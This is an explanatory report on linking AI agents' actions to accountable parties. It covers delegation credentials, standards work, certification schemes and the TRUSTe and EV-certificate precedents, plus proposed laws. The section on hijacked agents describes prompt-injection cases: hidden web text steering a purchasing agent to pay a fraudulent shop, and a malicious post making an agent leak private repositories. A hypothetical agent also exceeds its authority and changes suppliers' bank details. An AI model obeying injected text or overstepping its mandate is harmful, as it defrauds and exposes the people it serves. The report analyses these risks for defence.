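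That is enough for the price-comparison sub-agent, which only reads public pages. A shop that receives too many requests can slow them down or complain to the provider. But that isn't enough for an order, because the provider hasn't agreed to pay for the shelves. South also raises the possibility of a two-tier web in which anonymous agents have less access than identified ones.

GLEIF proposes an Agent Mandate Credential that connects an agent to a verified company. The chain begins with a digitally signed version of the company's Legal Entity Identifier, a code that is unique to that company worldwide. The next credential belongs to an officer of the company, who signs the agent's mandate. The mandate sets out the types of action, the amounts, the permitted counterparties and the dates.

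In GLEIF's main example, a chief financial officer lets a treasury agent exchange currencies up to a limit. The agent sends its instruction and the whole chain of credentials to the payment provider. The provider checks the chain, confirms that nobody has revoked the mandate and compares the transaction with the limit. It then pays with its own banking credentials, which the agent never sees.

This chain suits the shelving supplier because it leads to a company in a public register. But it is still a concept in a working paper that doesn't represent GLEIF's official position. GLEIF hasn't defined the credential's exact fields, and payment providers have no common way to check it. GLEIF also hasn't settled whether an agent may pass its mandate to a sub-agent or whether each sub-agent needs its own credential. GLEIF has an interest in the result because it runs the identifier system that the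 proposal depends on. A private person's agent would need a different starting point, because the chain begins with a company.

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator adapts passkeys, which people use in place of passwords, for AI agents. A passkey is a private key that works for only one website and is often stored in a phone's or laptop's secure hardware. Agents can't use ordinary passkeys because a person has to approve each login, so Ganesan gives the agent's keys to a separate program, the authenticator, which stores them in secure hardware and signs for the agent.

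The language model can ask to place an order but never has the key. Ordinary software identifies the connected website to the authenticator, so a fraudulent page can't get the model to log in to a fake shop with the real shop's key. The finance manager signs the mandate with her own passkey. For certain actions, such as payments to new suppliers, her phone shows the exact action, and her approval covers only that action.

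The supplier also learns how well the agent's keys are protected, on a scale from 0 (keys held in software) to 3 (hardware that also isolates the agent's code). Services could then, for example, require level 2 for any payment. Nobody has built the full system yet, so Ganesan has not measured its speed or how carefully people read the prompts.

| Design | What it links the action to | What it leaves open |
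|---|---|---|
| On-behalf-of tokens | A user's login and a particular agent | Whether anyone can trace the login to a real person |
| Signed web requests | The company that runs the agent | Who the user is and what they allowed |
| Agent Mandate Credential | A registered company, through one of its officers | Sub-agents, and agents of private individuals |
| Agent Authenticator | A human approver and a protected key | Whether the approver can commit the firm |

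For the shelving order, it is probably best to combine GLEIF's chain, which identifies the firm, with secure hardware, which protects the agent's key. GLEIF describes a similar system from the security company Terminal 3. An AI model plans the work, while separate software in secure hardware holds the credentials, checks each action against the rules and signs it.

### Standards work at NIST and the IETF

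As of mid-2026, nobody had ratified a single standard for agent identity, according to Forkast's *What is agent identity*. In a NIST concept paper, Booth and colleagues were still asking basic questions, such as what information an agent's identity must include. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, which Galluzzo (2026) was due to discuss on 10 November in the conference session *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

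NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) on 27 October as the second post in a series on its cybersecurity blog. The post can guide developers, but it isn't binding. The NIST project so far excludes external agents from untrusted sources but may cover them later, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*.

*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at IETF 127, held in San Francisco in November 2026. Two existing working groups dealt with it. OAuth develops the access standard of the same name, and WIMSE works on identities for running programs. A separate "birds of a feather" session called AUDIT discussed how to trace delegation between agents. The IETF often uses such sessions to decide whether a topic needs its own working group.

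The joint session of OAuth and WIMSE revisited a long-standing ambiguity about whether the identifier OAuth gives each client stands for a piece of software or for one running copy of it. If it identifies only the software, the supplier can't use it to tell which firm's agent placed the order.

Anyone can submit an internet draft to the IETF, so a draft's existence is weak evidence of support for it. Ganesan cites AAuth, in which each agent signs every request with its own key, and PTV, which ties an agent's identity to hardware evidence about its model. Both are proposals from individuals. AIMS, which combines program identities with delegated access, is further along because the WIMSE working group has adopted it, but it is still a draft. A supplier that builds its ordering system around any of the three may have to rebuild it when the text changes.

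### Shared accounts, stolen keys and hijacked agents

In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a procurement agent much like the firm's. To save time, its developers let it use an existing service account (a login meant for software) with broad purchasing permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that exceed the agent's authority and contracts renewed at outdated prices. The agent also changed suppliers' bank details during a data clean-up, and the finance system approved the changes automatically.

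A separate identity for the agent would have shown which program changed the bank details, but it wouldn't have prevented the damage. The agent also needed a grant that excluded bank details.

Some older purchasing systems accept only the shared account. South suggests putting a gateway in front of them that checks the agent's own credential and then uses the shared account on the agent's behalf. The gateway's log would show which agent acted and for whom, but the purchasing system's log would still show only the shared account, so investigators would have to match the two logs.

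Stolen keys are a more serious problem because they link actions to the wrong party. In the Nx attack of 2025, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, as Ganesan recounts. Ganesan also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to tools, in which 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens that work for anyone who copies them. If a thief signs an order with the purchasing agent's key, the chain leads to the firm, and the supplier has seemingly strong evidence against a customer that did not place the order.

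Secure hardware prevents a thief from copying the key. A malicious program on the same computer could still use the hardware to sign an order, so the authenticator refuses requests from programs it didn't start. An attacker with administrator rights can defeat this check. Each signature also includes a counter that must go up every time. If the supplier receives number 52 after number 57, somebody may have copied the key, and the supplier should stop accepting it.

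Ganesan compares the design with five groups of real attacks and concludes that it would have blocked three and contained two. These are Ganesan's own judgements from incident reports, and nobody has tested them.

The link helps least when an attacker hijacks an agent that has a valid mandate. If hidden text in a web page leads the purchasing agent to pay €1,900 to a fraudulent shop, the agent still signs the payment with its own key. The chain correctly shows that the firm authorised the agent and that the agent made the payment, but it doesn't show that the attacker chose the payee.

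A narrower mandate would reduce the damage. In one of Ganesan's cases, a malicious post in a public code repository caused an agent to copy material from its user's private repositories into public view. The agent's token gave it access to every repository the user could reach. A mandate for specific repositories would have kept the rest private, though the attacker could still have misused the ones it covered. The firm could likewise limit its agent to ten approved suppliers, but it would then miss a better price from an eleventh.

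Asking a person to approve a payment doesn't always help either. The finance manager's phone might show a payment of €1,900 for shelves to a shop with a plausible name, and she has no obvious reason to refuse. Her signature then makes the payment harder for the firm to dispute. To show what happened, the log has to include the web pages the agent read before it chose the shop, because from the signatures alone the payment would look like an ordinary purchase.

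### Which actions need a link

Flanagan mentions several reasons for identifying agents, such as settling who is liable, offering agents a more efficient service, keeping out malicious requests and protecting businesses that depend on human visitors. Each purpose calls for different information, and some may not require identifying the agent at all. A shop with an overloaded website, for example, can limit the number of requests without knowing who sent them.

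A sensible test is whether the action could leave somebody else with a loss or an obligation that they can't undo themselves.

| Action | What the other party needs to know | Suitable link |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a public price | That the requests won't overload the site | None, or the provider's signature |
| Asking for a trade discount | That the buyer is a business | Proof of that fact, without a name |
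| Ordering €1,700 of shelving on credit | Who will pay, and whether the agent may order | The full chain to the firm |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | That an authorised person wants the change | The full chain and that person's own approval |
| Publishing claims about a named person | Where to complain and, if necessary, whom to sue | A pseudonym that an intermediary can trace |

The way a deal is set up can change how much one party needs to know about the other. If the firm pays for the shelving in advance, the supplier has much less need to know who the firm is, although it still needs a delivery address. The supplier's records would then contain less for a thief to steal.

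Speed is another reason to be selective. South describes an agent that is told once to move an advertising budget to wherever it gets the most clicks, and then makes hundreds of changes within seconds. No person could usefully approve each one. The agent can instead tag every change with a reference to the same signed grant, so that investigators can trace any of them later.

### What linked records reveal

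A chain that lets a supplier trace an order can also let other people trace the customer. Flanagan suggests that people might ask an agent to manage a medical condition, look for affordable housing, find new work without current clients knowing, or work out whether they can afford to retire. If the agent uses the same identifier everywhere, a company that buys records from a pharmacy, a property site and a job board can combine them into a profile of one person.

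An agent's records may reveal more about a person than website tracking does. A browsing history might show that somebody visited several airlines' sites. The agent's instructions might show that they need a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a set amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No company involved in the booking needs to know all of that. A mandate that states its purpose in detail gives the airline better evidence of what the agent may do, but it also reveals more about the customer.

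Businesses have similar worries. GLEIF notes that payment records can expose a company's suppliers, prices and financial plans, especially when agents make payments on ledgers that anyone can read. The chain also exposes employees, because an Agent Mandate Credential identifies the officer who signed the mandate. After 50 orders, the shelving supplier may know who approves the firm's purchases and when, which would help anyone planning to impersonate her.

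The objection is strongest for private individuals and for actions that don't affect anyone else. It is weaker for the shelving order, because a supplier that gives credit to a company normally expects to know the company's name.

If the firm deletes a former employee's details from a tamper-evident log, the later hashes no longer match. The firm can avoid this by storing personal details in a separate file and logging only a hash of those details combined with a random number. If it later deletes the details and the number, the chain stays intact and the remaining hash reveals practically nothing.

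### Pseudonyms for each service

An agent can use a different name with each service. Its software keeps a long secret number *k* and computes a pseudonym for each service *s*:

pseudonym = hash(k, s)

The shelving supplier sees the same pseudonym every time, so it can recognise a returning customer or refuse one that didn't pay. A stationery shop sees a different pseudonym, and the two companies can't match them without *k*. South and colleagues suggest a similar separation on a larger scale, with one credential for a person's work and another for their private life. Separate credentials also let a service refuse an agent that tries to use work documents to fill in a personal form.

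The other information in an order can undo this protection. Two shops that deliver to the same address can tell they have the same customer without a common identifier. The credential itself can also identify the customer. Suppose 100,000 customers use the same agent product, and each credential shows one of 20 tool lists, one of ten spending limits and one of 12 expiry months. That makes 2,400 combinations, so on average only about 42 customers share each one. Adding the customer's town might narrow the match to a single person.

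Ganesan acknowledges that services can also use hardware evidence to link an agent's activities, and reduces the risk by sending only the protection level, from 0 to 3. Anonymous credentials based on zero-knowledge proofs could reduce it further, but Ganesan leaves them for later work. With on-behalf-of tokens, the login provider may also see every service that checks a token, so it could know about all the shops that a person uses anonymously.

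Pseudonyms also make it harder to exclude dishonest customers. If the firm can create a new secret number at will, it can leave a bill unpaid and return to the supplier under a new name. An issuer can prevent this by allowing each company only one pseudonym per service, as personhood credentials do for people. But the issuer must then know who its customers are and be good at spotting duplicates.

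### Identity held by an intermediary

In identity escrow, an intermediary holds the real name behind a pseudonym and releases it only on a lawful request. The supplier sees that the agent has a verified principal, but learns who it is only if the firm refuses to pay and the supplier gets a court order.

GLEIF gives the example of zERC20, a system for private digital payments that plans to give each account a "view key" showing all its incoming and outgoing transfers. After a valid and legally binding request, the operator will be able to give the key to an investigating authority without the account holder's consent. Other accounts stay private, but an inquiry into one disputed payment could also reveal the account holder's payments to a doctor or a political party. A separate key for each transaction would suit a single dispute better.

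The main weakness for the supplier is cost, because it has to go to court just to find out whom to sue. A cheaper procedure, in which the intermediary instead of a court decides whether a complaint is convincing, would help honest suppliers, but it would also help anyone who invents a complaint to unmask a critic. An intermediary that forwards messages avoids some of these problems, because the supplier can ask for its money without learning the firm's name. The supplier still needs a court if the firm ignores the message.

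The intermediary's database is a danger to customers because it contains the names behind thousands of pseudonyms. A single theft could expose them all, and a government could add to the reasons for opening it. Customers may also disagree about which country's law should apply if the intermediary and the supplier are in different countries.

Dividing the secret among several organisations reduces the risk of theft. Suppose three organisations each hold a part, any two parts are enough to reveal a name, and each organisation has a 1% chance a year of losing its part to a thief. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets two parts in the same year is about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single holder. Lawful requests take longer, because two organisations have to examine each one. The arrangement also gives little protection against a government that can give orders to all three,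 so it works best if the organisations are in different countries.

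## Who issues credentials, and what earlier certification schemes show

Every chain of signatures behind the shelving order starts with an issuer. The supplier's software can confirm that the issuer signed a claim, but not how carefully the issuer checked it. Five kinds of organisation could sign claims about the purchasing agent.

| Issuer | What it can observe | Who pays it | What it loses if a claim is false |
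|---|---|---|---|
| Agent developer | Its own code, tools and instructions, but not always each customer's settings | Its customers, when they buy the agent | Sales, and perhaps a lawsuit |
| Cloud platform | Which software runs on its machines, but not what the firm has authorised | The companies it hosts | Little, unless a law or contract makes it pay |
| Private auditor | What the developer shows it, and the results of its own tests | Usually the company it examines | Its reputation, and later its fees |
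| Industry body | Members' documents and complaints about them | Its members | The good name its members share |
| Public authority | Official registers, and records it can force companies to produce | Taxpayers, or fees set by law | Public confidence, but seldom money |

The developer knows the agent best but also has the most to gain from describing it favorably. A public authority has less reason to do so, but few authorities employ people who can test a payment tool. This is another reason to split the credential among several issuers, with the developer signing only what nobody else can check.

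### AIUC-1, a private certificate for agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched the AIUC-1 certification scheme in 2025. Rune Kvist, who heads the company, bases the idea on the history of insurance. Insurers helped create the laboratories that test electrical appliances, and car insurers built crash-test standards. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing," he told Fortune (2025). Investors have since put $40 million into the company, according to *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026).

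AIUC sent the July 2026 version of its rules, along with its *Response to Consultation*, to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The rules contain 51 active requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Some require documents, such as an acceptable-use policy. Six require outside tests at least every three months, covering hostile inputs, harmful outputs, outputs beyond the agent's purpose, risks the customer has defined, invented facts and tool calls. To test the purchasing agent's tool calls, the tester would try to make it pay for something outside its authority.

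Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) by Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC accredited. AIUC first looks for gaps in the company's safeguards and helps to fill them. It then tests the agent, and then an outside auditor examines the evidence. AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate. The audit is annual, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter.

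One holder is ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents. PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* also names the coding tool Cursor as a holder. AiNews reports that ElevenLabs's certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks and made the company eligible for insurance. That total doesn't show how many trials an agent passed, or how many were variations on one attack. If an agent passed 5,000 independent trials, divided equally between safety, security, reliability and privacy, its failure rate in each area would be below 0.24% with 95% confidence.

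The rules distinguish between what a company "should" do and what it "may" do, and make some requirements optional. This matters for the five minimum operating conditions.

| Minimum condition | What AIUC-1 asks for |
|---|---|
| Answerable party | Named people inside the company who approve changes and handle failures |
| Working limits | Restrictions on tool calls, with caps on transactions, and outside tests every quarter |
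| Reliable records | Logs of the agent's activity; making them tamper-evident is a "may" |
| Working stop | Plans for failures, which can include freezing the system; controls that let users pause or stop the agent are optional |
| Current declaration | Approval of changes to the model and main instructions; a cryptographic identity for each agent is a "may" |

The scheme covers limits best. Tamper-evident logs are optional, so a shelving supplier that wants them would have to ask whether the certified company chose to keep them. For the two requirements on cyberattacks and mass-casualty weapons, the main evidence is the model developer's own test results, so certification on those subjects depends largely on trusting the developer.

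AIUC's insurance covers losses of up to $50 million and is backed by other insurers, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. AIUC sells it to AI companies so that they can protect their business customers. In the shelving order, the business customer is the purchasing firm. The supplier is neither the insured company nor its customer, so it should not assume the policy would pay for nine unwanted packs of shelves.

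### Who would lose from a bad AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC writes the rules for AIUC-1, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certified companies can get. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser considers this combination of roles the most important question about the scheme. He compares it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated. The company seeking a certificate also picks its auditor and, because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", decides which agent to submit. A software company that offers its purchasing agent with and without an email tool could submit only the version without it and advertise the certificate beside both.

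Schellman's account of the process points to another conflict of interest. AIUC helps companies fix their safeguards before testing them, so a failed test would reflect partly on AIUC's own advice.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. This reason is stronger the more of each loss AIUC bears. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, a security vendor's guide, reports that AIUC earns commission on a partner insurer's policies and does not carry the full risk.

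The share of losses an issuer bears strongly affects its incentive to test carefully. Suppose a certificate and its insurance bring an issuer €20,000, and a careless test would let through an agent with a 2% chance of causing a €2 million loss. The expected loss is €40,000. An issuer that bore all of it would do better to refuse the certificate. An issuer that bore a tenth would expect to lose €4,000 and still gain €16,000 overall. The partner insurer could drop an issuer whose certified agents kept causing claims, but only after several years of expensive claims.

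AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few certifiers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence", because many companies would then have the same blind spot.

### The TRUSTe privacy seal

In the late 1990s, companies began paying an organisation called TRUSTe for a privacy seal to display on their websites. By the following decade, the seal cost up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than sites without it.

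Edelman took about half a million popular websites and compared which ones held the seal in January 2006 with their safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, which tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software gave every sign-up form a different email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and checked for spyware. Edelman did the same for BBBOnLine, a rival seal with stricter admission requirements.

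| Group | Trustworthy sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

For a seal to be a reason to trust its holder, trustworthy sites must be more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

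P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In these figures, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he considered only sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail an automatic test.

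Adverse selection occurs when the people most eager to get something are those the other side least wants to have it. A well-known shop gains little from a certification seal because customers already trust it. A site that plans to sell its visitors' addresses gains a lot, and if the issuer barely checks, it can get the seal as easily as an honest site. A single sign-up at Maxmoolah, a certified site, led to 485 emails a week.

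TRUSTe had little financial reason to reject sites, since it earned a fee only when it approved one. It reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

Edelman suggests that a worthless seal can survive because some visitors learn slowly and the seal's first members give it a good name. TRUSTe had 28 certified sites in January 1998, and SiteAdvisor later rated none of them untrustworthy. By January 2006 TRUSTe's full list had 1,554 sites, of which 3.4% were rated untrustworthy. The trend is approximate because Edelman had to apply recent ratings to earlier years.

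TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's findings, since a site can correct its privacy policy and still send too much email. TRUSTe's rules did not restrict spyware or the volume of email, so SiteAdvisor was partly testing for things the seal never covered. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. The study is therefore better evidence that the seal misled people than that TRUSTe broke its own rules.

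BBBOnLine did better, probably because it examined applicants in more detail and required them to join a local branch with its own rules. But its advantage over unsealed sites is based on three bad sites, so it was not statistically significant. The careful checks also caused a backlog. BBBOnLine reported only 631 certificates in all and later closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

### Extended validation certificates

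An ordinary website certificate shows that its holder controls a web address. For an extended validation (EV) certificate, the issuer also verifies the company behind the site, which takes days or weeks and costs more. Browsers used to display the company's name beside the address, so that visitors to a fake site might notice the name was missing.

*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people did notice. For two weeks in January 2019, the Google researchers compared 1% of users of Chrome's standard version, who no longer saw company names, with another 1% who still saw them. Each group included millions of copies of the browser.

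| Behaviour on sites with EV certificates | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted a form | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Accepted a suggestion to fill in saved card details | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Started a download | 3.77% | 3.44% |
| Left by closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Opened the box with information about the site | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant, and users may have clicked the large label by accident. Among the 20 most visited EV sites, one had slightly fewer visits when the name was hidden.

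The researchers also showed login pages for PayPal or HSBC to 1,242 people in the United States and Britain. Some pages gave the company's country as Mexico, Russia or Brazil, because an attacker can register a company with the same name in another country and get a genuine EV certificate for it. The wrong country did not significantly change how comfortable people felt about logging in, and no more than 8% of any group mentioned it.

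The Chrome experiment hid the name on genuine sites, so it imitated an attack in which everything but the name looks right. The name might help more on a site with an odd address. The makers of Chrome and Firefox evidently thought it did not help enough, since they announced in August 2019 that they were dropping the display (Hunt, *How Everything We're Told About Website Identity Assurance is Wrong*).

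EV certificates failed differently from TRUSTe's. Even an accurate certificate does little good if people behave the same way without it. Thompson and colleagues think full-page warnings are more promising than a reassuring label, because users have to respond to them.

### When software reads the credential

Software can largely solve the problem of people not reading labels. The supplier's ordering system can check every credential and refuse the order if the check fails, much as a browser's full-page warning stops a visitor. It can also compare company registration numbers, so it would reject a foreign company using another company's name.

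Somebody still has to choose the rule for which agents to accept. If only 5% of purchasing agents carry credentials, a supplier that refuses the rest would lose most of its orders from agents. It will probably accept them all and store the credentials without reading them, with the same result as on the web. Like the other checks, the credential check has to run in ordinary code, outside the language model.

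Adverse selection could become worse with AI agents. A person who sees a seal on a suspicious website may leave anyway, but software that checks only for a valid credential treats all certified agents alike. A fraudster can read the published requirements, build an agent that barely meets them and run thousands of copies.

But software makes it easier to check whether a credential predicts reliability. A large marketplace can record which orders went unpaid and compare agents certified by each issuer with uncertified ones, repeating Edelman's test every month. A small supplier receives too few orders to do this. If 2% of orders from certified agents are bad, the supplier has a 36% chance of seeing no bad orders in its first 50. It would need to share results with other suppliers or buy them from somebody who collects them.

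Issuers that depend on fees from the companies they certify have an incentive to be lenient, and software does not remove it. The incentive influences their decisions before a credential exists, and a lenient issuer's signature passes the same check as a strict issuer's.

### Audits of issuers

Issuers can themselves be audited. The international standards body ISO has published rules, ISO/IEC 42006, for organisations that audit and certify companies' management of AI. The rules are meant to ensure that certifiers are competent and consistent, but they cover how a company manages AI as a whole, and a well-managed company could still have a purchasing agent with a broken spending limit. AIUC-1 certification does involve testing particular agents, but AIUC accredits its own auditors, so no outside body oversees it as accreditation bodies oversee ISO certifiers.

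An outside inspector could also retest a random sample of certified agents. If 5% of an issuer's certificates are false and the inspector retests 60, the chance of finding at least one is about 95%, provided the tests detect the fault. The inspector has to choose the sample, or the issuer will offer its best work. Assigning auditors by lot and paying them from a common fund would also prevent companies from looking for a lenient one.

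### Public logs of certificates

Issuers of website certificates already submit each new one to public logs, under a system called Certificate Transparency. Anyone can search the logs, and their operators can add entries but cannot secretly remove them. Chrome rejects a new public website certificate that lacks proof of logging. The logs arrange hashes in a tree, so it takes only about 20 hashes to prove that a log of a million certificates includes a particular one.

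A similar log for agents would let the firm discover that an issuer had certified an agent in the firm's name without its knowledge. The log would not show whether the auditor had tested the payment tool, but it would let researchers study issuers. Edelman could compare certified and uncertified sites only because the issuers published their member lists.

The log would be more useful if it also included withdrawals, failed attempts and complaints. Edelman proposes that regulators either make certifiers publish complaints or collect the complaints themselves, as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has taken a smaller step by letting companies in its public registry display the AIUC-1 mark. That helps a buyer confirm a certificate, but a list of certified companies doesn't show how often an issuer refuses certification.

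A full log would also reveal which firms use which agents. Issuers could log hashes instead of names, but that would make the log much less useful to researchers.

### Liability for false certificates

Under Edelman's proposal, a certifier that failed to take reasonable care would have to compensate people who relied on its mistake. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certificates, although the seal had little purpose except to be relied on. AIUC likewise writes that certification does not guarantee safety or transfer accountability away from the company that uses the agent.

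In the example of the €20,000 certificate, full liability would turn the careless issuer's expected gain of €16,000 into an expected loss of €20,000. Real courts would be less predictable. Edelman notes that similar claims against credit rating agencies and financial auditors have had mixed results. An auditor that ran 300 clean trials and recorded them honestly would probably not be negligent if the agent failed on the next order, so the supplier would still bear that loss. A small auditor might also go bankrupt after one large claim, so it would need insurance or a bond of its own.

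Liability would probably make certificates more expensive and rarer. That may be acceptable for agents that move large sums, but the firm with the €2,000 limit might not find a careful issuer willing to serve it.

### Claims narrow enough to test

Issuers can reduce all these problems by claiming less. TRUSTe checked privacy policies, but visitors assumed it had checked the whole business. An EV certificate establishes a company's legal identity but not its honesty. Seals are easy to misread in this way because they combine many findings into one mark.

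Software can read each claim in a credential separately, so it doesn't need a single mark. A credential could replace "safe purchasing agent" with the statement that on 1 December 2026 the auditor attempted 40 payments above €2,000 through version 3.2 of the payment tool, and that the tool blocked all of them. An inspector could repeat the test, and a court could decide whether the statement was false when the auditor signed it. The supplier's software could require this claim for orders on credit and ignore it for catalogue requests.

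AIUC recommends something similar for banks. The assessor would record the configuration it examined, the agent's operating limits, any unresolved findings and the changes that require a new assessment. AIUC also advises keeping records of inputs, tool calls and approvals instead of treating the model's written reasoning as proof of what happened, because that reasoning may not match the steps the model took.

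Narrow claims leave more work for the supplier, which has to decide which combination is enough for a €1,700 order. They will also leave out some important qualities. Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the tests behind AIUC-1's safety and society requirements, because those requirements involve judgement and a company can sometimes meet them with documents alone. An issuer could omit such requirements from the credential, or list them separately, with the evidence and the name of whoever made the judgement.

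## Whether credentials should be required

However carefully an issuer words its claims, they help the shelving supplier only if the purchasing agent carries a credential. A law could require agents to carry one. The argument for such a law has five premises:

- Counterparties cannot judge an unfamiliar agent for themselves.
- A credential gives them reliable information about it.
- They will act on that information.
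- They can refuse or restrict agents that have no credential.
- The benefit exceeds the cost.

Even if all five hold, a law may be unnecessary, because suppliers can ask for credentials without one. Once most honest agents carry a credential, a missing one becomes a warning sign, and the remaining honest firms will get credentials to avoid suspicion. This works poorly at the start, when hardly any agents have credentials. It also doesn't help people who never chose to deal with an agent, such as Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer.

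### Examining the premises

*Severe control over AI agents*, a forum post that builds on the 2024 ID proposal by Chan and colleagues, raises the question of how people will know who owns an agent before they deal with it. Often they won't, but a supplier can still protect itself by asking for payment in advance, ringing the firm the agent claims to represent on its published number, or selling only to existing customers. It mainly needs the agent to have a credential when it gives credit to strangers, or when checking by hand would cost more than the order is worth.

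How reliable the information is depends on the claim. An issuer can quickly check the firm's registration and the finance manager's signature, but supporting a claim of a very low failure rate takes thousands of trials. A law requiring such claims would force firms to pay for evidence that the next model version may make out of date.

People hardly noticed company names in their browsers, so software should act on credentials instead. Whether a business refuses agents without credentials depends on how many honest agents have them. Suppose a marketplace receives 10,000 orders from agents each month, of which 100 are fraudulent. It earns €20 on an honest order and loses €500 on a fraudulent one. Agents with credentials place 60% of the honest orders and 30 of the fraudulent ones. Refusing all other orders would prevent 70 frauds and save €35,000, but the marketplace would lose €79,200 from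 3,960 honest orders, so it will keep accepting agents without credentials.

If a law raised the share of honest orders with credentials to 98%, refusing orders without them would cost the marketplace only €3,960 in lost orders. Refusal becomes profitable once that share passes about 82%, so a legal requirement can make checking worthwhile where voluntary credentials would not. The result also depends on how easily fraudsters get credentials. If 90 of the 100 fraudulent orders came with one, the marketplace would gain only about €1,000 a month from refusing orders without credentials, even if 98% of honest orders had them.

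A marketplace that requires agents to have credentials can enforce the rule only against agents it recognises, and an agent that works through an ordinary browser looks like a human customer. To stop such agents reliably, the marketplace would have to make its human customers prove that they are human.

The costs could easily exceed the benefits. In the example, refusal at 98% brings a net gain of about €31,000 a month. If the orders come from 1,000 agents and each credential costs €600 a year, the credentials cost €50,000 a month. The requirement would lose money if the agents used only this marketplace, and pay for itself if they used two like it. These numbers are invented, so a legislator would need real estimates, above all of how many fraudsters would get credentials.

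### The AI AGENT Act

Mark Warner, a Democratic US senator from Virginia, released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. The draft, which his office published as *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), is mainly a competition measure. It would let users of online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers appoint outside agents to shop, post or change settings for them. The platforms would have to admit those agents on the same terms as the users themselves.

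Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* gives the example of a customer who could send her own agent to manage her purchases on Amazon. If she used Amazon's assistant Alexa instead, Amazon would have to ensure that Alexa acted in her interests, not Amazon's.

In exchange, the company that provides the agent must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The agent also takes on duties like those of a fiduciary, such as a trustee, who must put another person's interests first. It may not profit at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm or use the user's data for advertising. It must act with ordinary care, keep real-time records, and get the user's express permission before passing its authority to another company's agent. Users cannot waive these duties by contract.

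The FTC could let providers register by attesting to their own compliance. The FTC or an independent certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft is unclear about whether the agent must wait for the result before using a platform. Certification by a recognised body would create a rebuttable presumption of compliance, so anyone accusing the provider of a breach would need evidence to overcome it. The FTC could not recognise a body that earns most of its revenue from one provider or platform. A body with three clients that each supply a third of its revenue would qualify, even though the companies it certifies would be paying for all its work.

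Counterparties would learn little from the registry. A platform could verify an agent's identity and registration, using standards that NIST would identify or write. The provider would not have to disclose the model, the tools or any spending limit. The agent's records are for the user, who can tell the agent to delete them, so they might be gone when a seller needs them in a dispute.

The duties are also owed almost entirely to the user. An agent that deceived a seller to get its user a better price might not breach them, unless the deception could foreseeably harm the user. The draft addresses harm to businesses from fraud, misuse or mistakes by agents only by setting up a group of federal agencies to develop proposals.

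The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) finds the same gap in the bill as introduced, which does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user or who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. If a user asks for a good hotel in New York and the agent books one far more expensive than the user expected, the user, the hotel, the platform and the provider would still have to argue over who pays.

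The shelving supplier is far too small to count as a large platform, so the draft would not cover the purchasing agent's order. Even if the agent shopped on Amazon, the draft might not help the firm, because the right it gives "each end user" to appoint an agent appears under a heading about individuals.

In late July, the bill was pending before the Senate's commerce committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, Warner will have to reintroduce it.

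### Estonia's agent code

Estonia began with a much broader plan. In June 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a proposal to let AI agents act for people, companies and organisations within defined limits. According to the Estonian Government's *Prime Minister Michal*, he wanted it to be clear who acts on whose behalf, with what rights, and who is ultimately responsible. ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026) reports that an owner could, for example, limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment or spending up to a fixed sum. These limits would have been similar to the signed grants in a delegation chain.

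Estonia already has a system that lets one person act for another online, and it planned to extend this system to software agents without making them legal persons. In the personal essay *Built for Delegation*, Ilves (2026) says that some headlines misunderstood this as giving bots legal rights.

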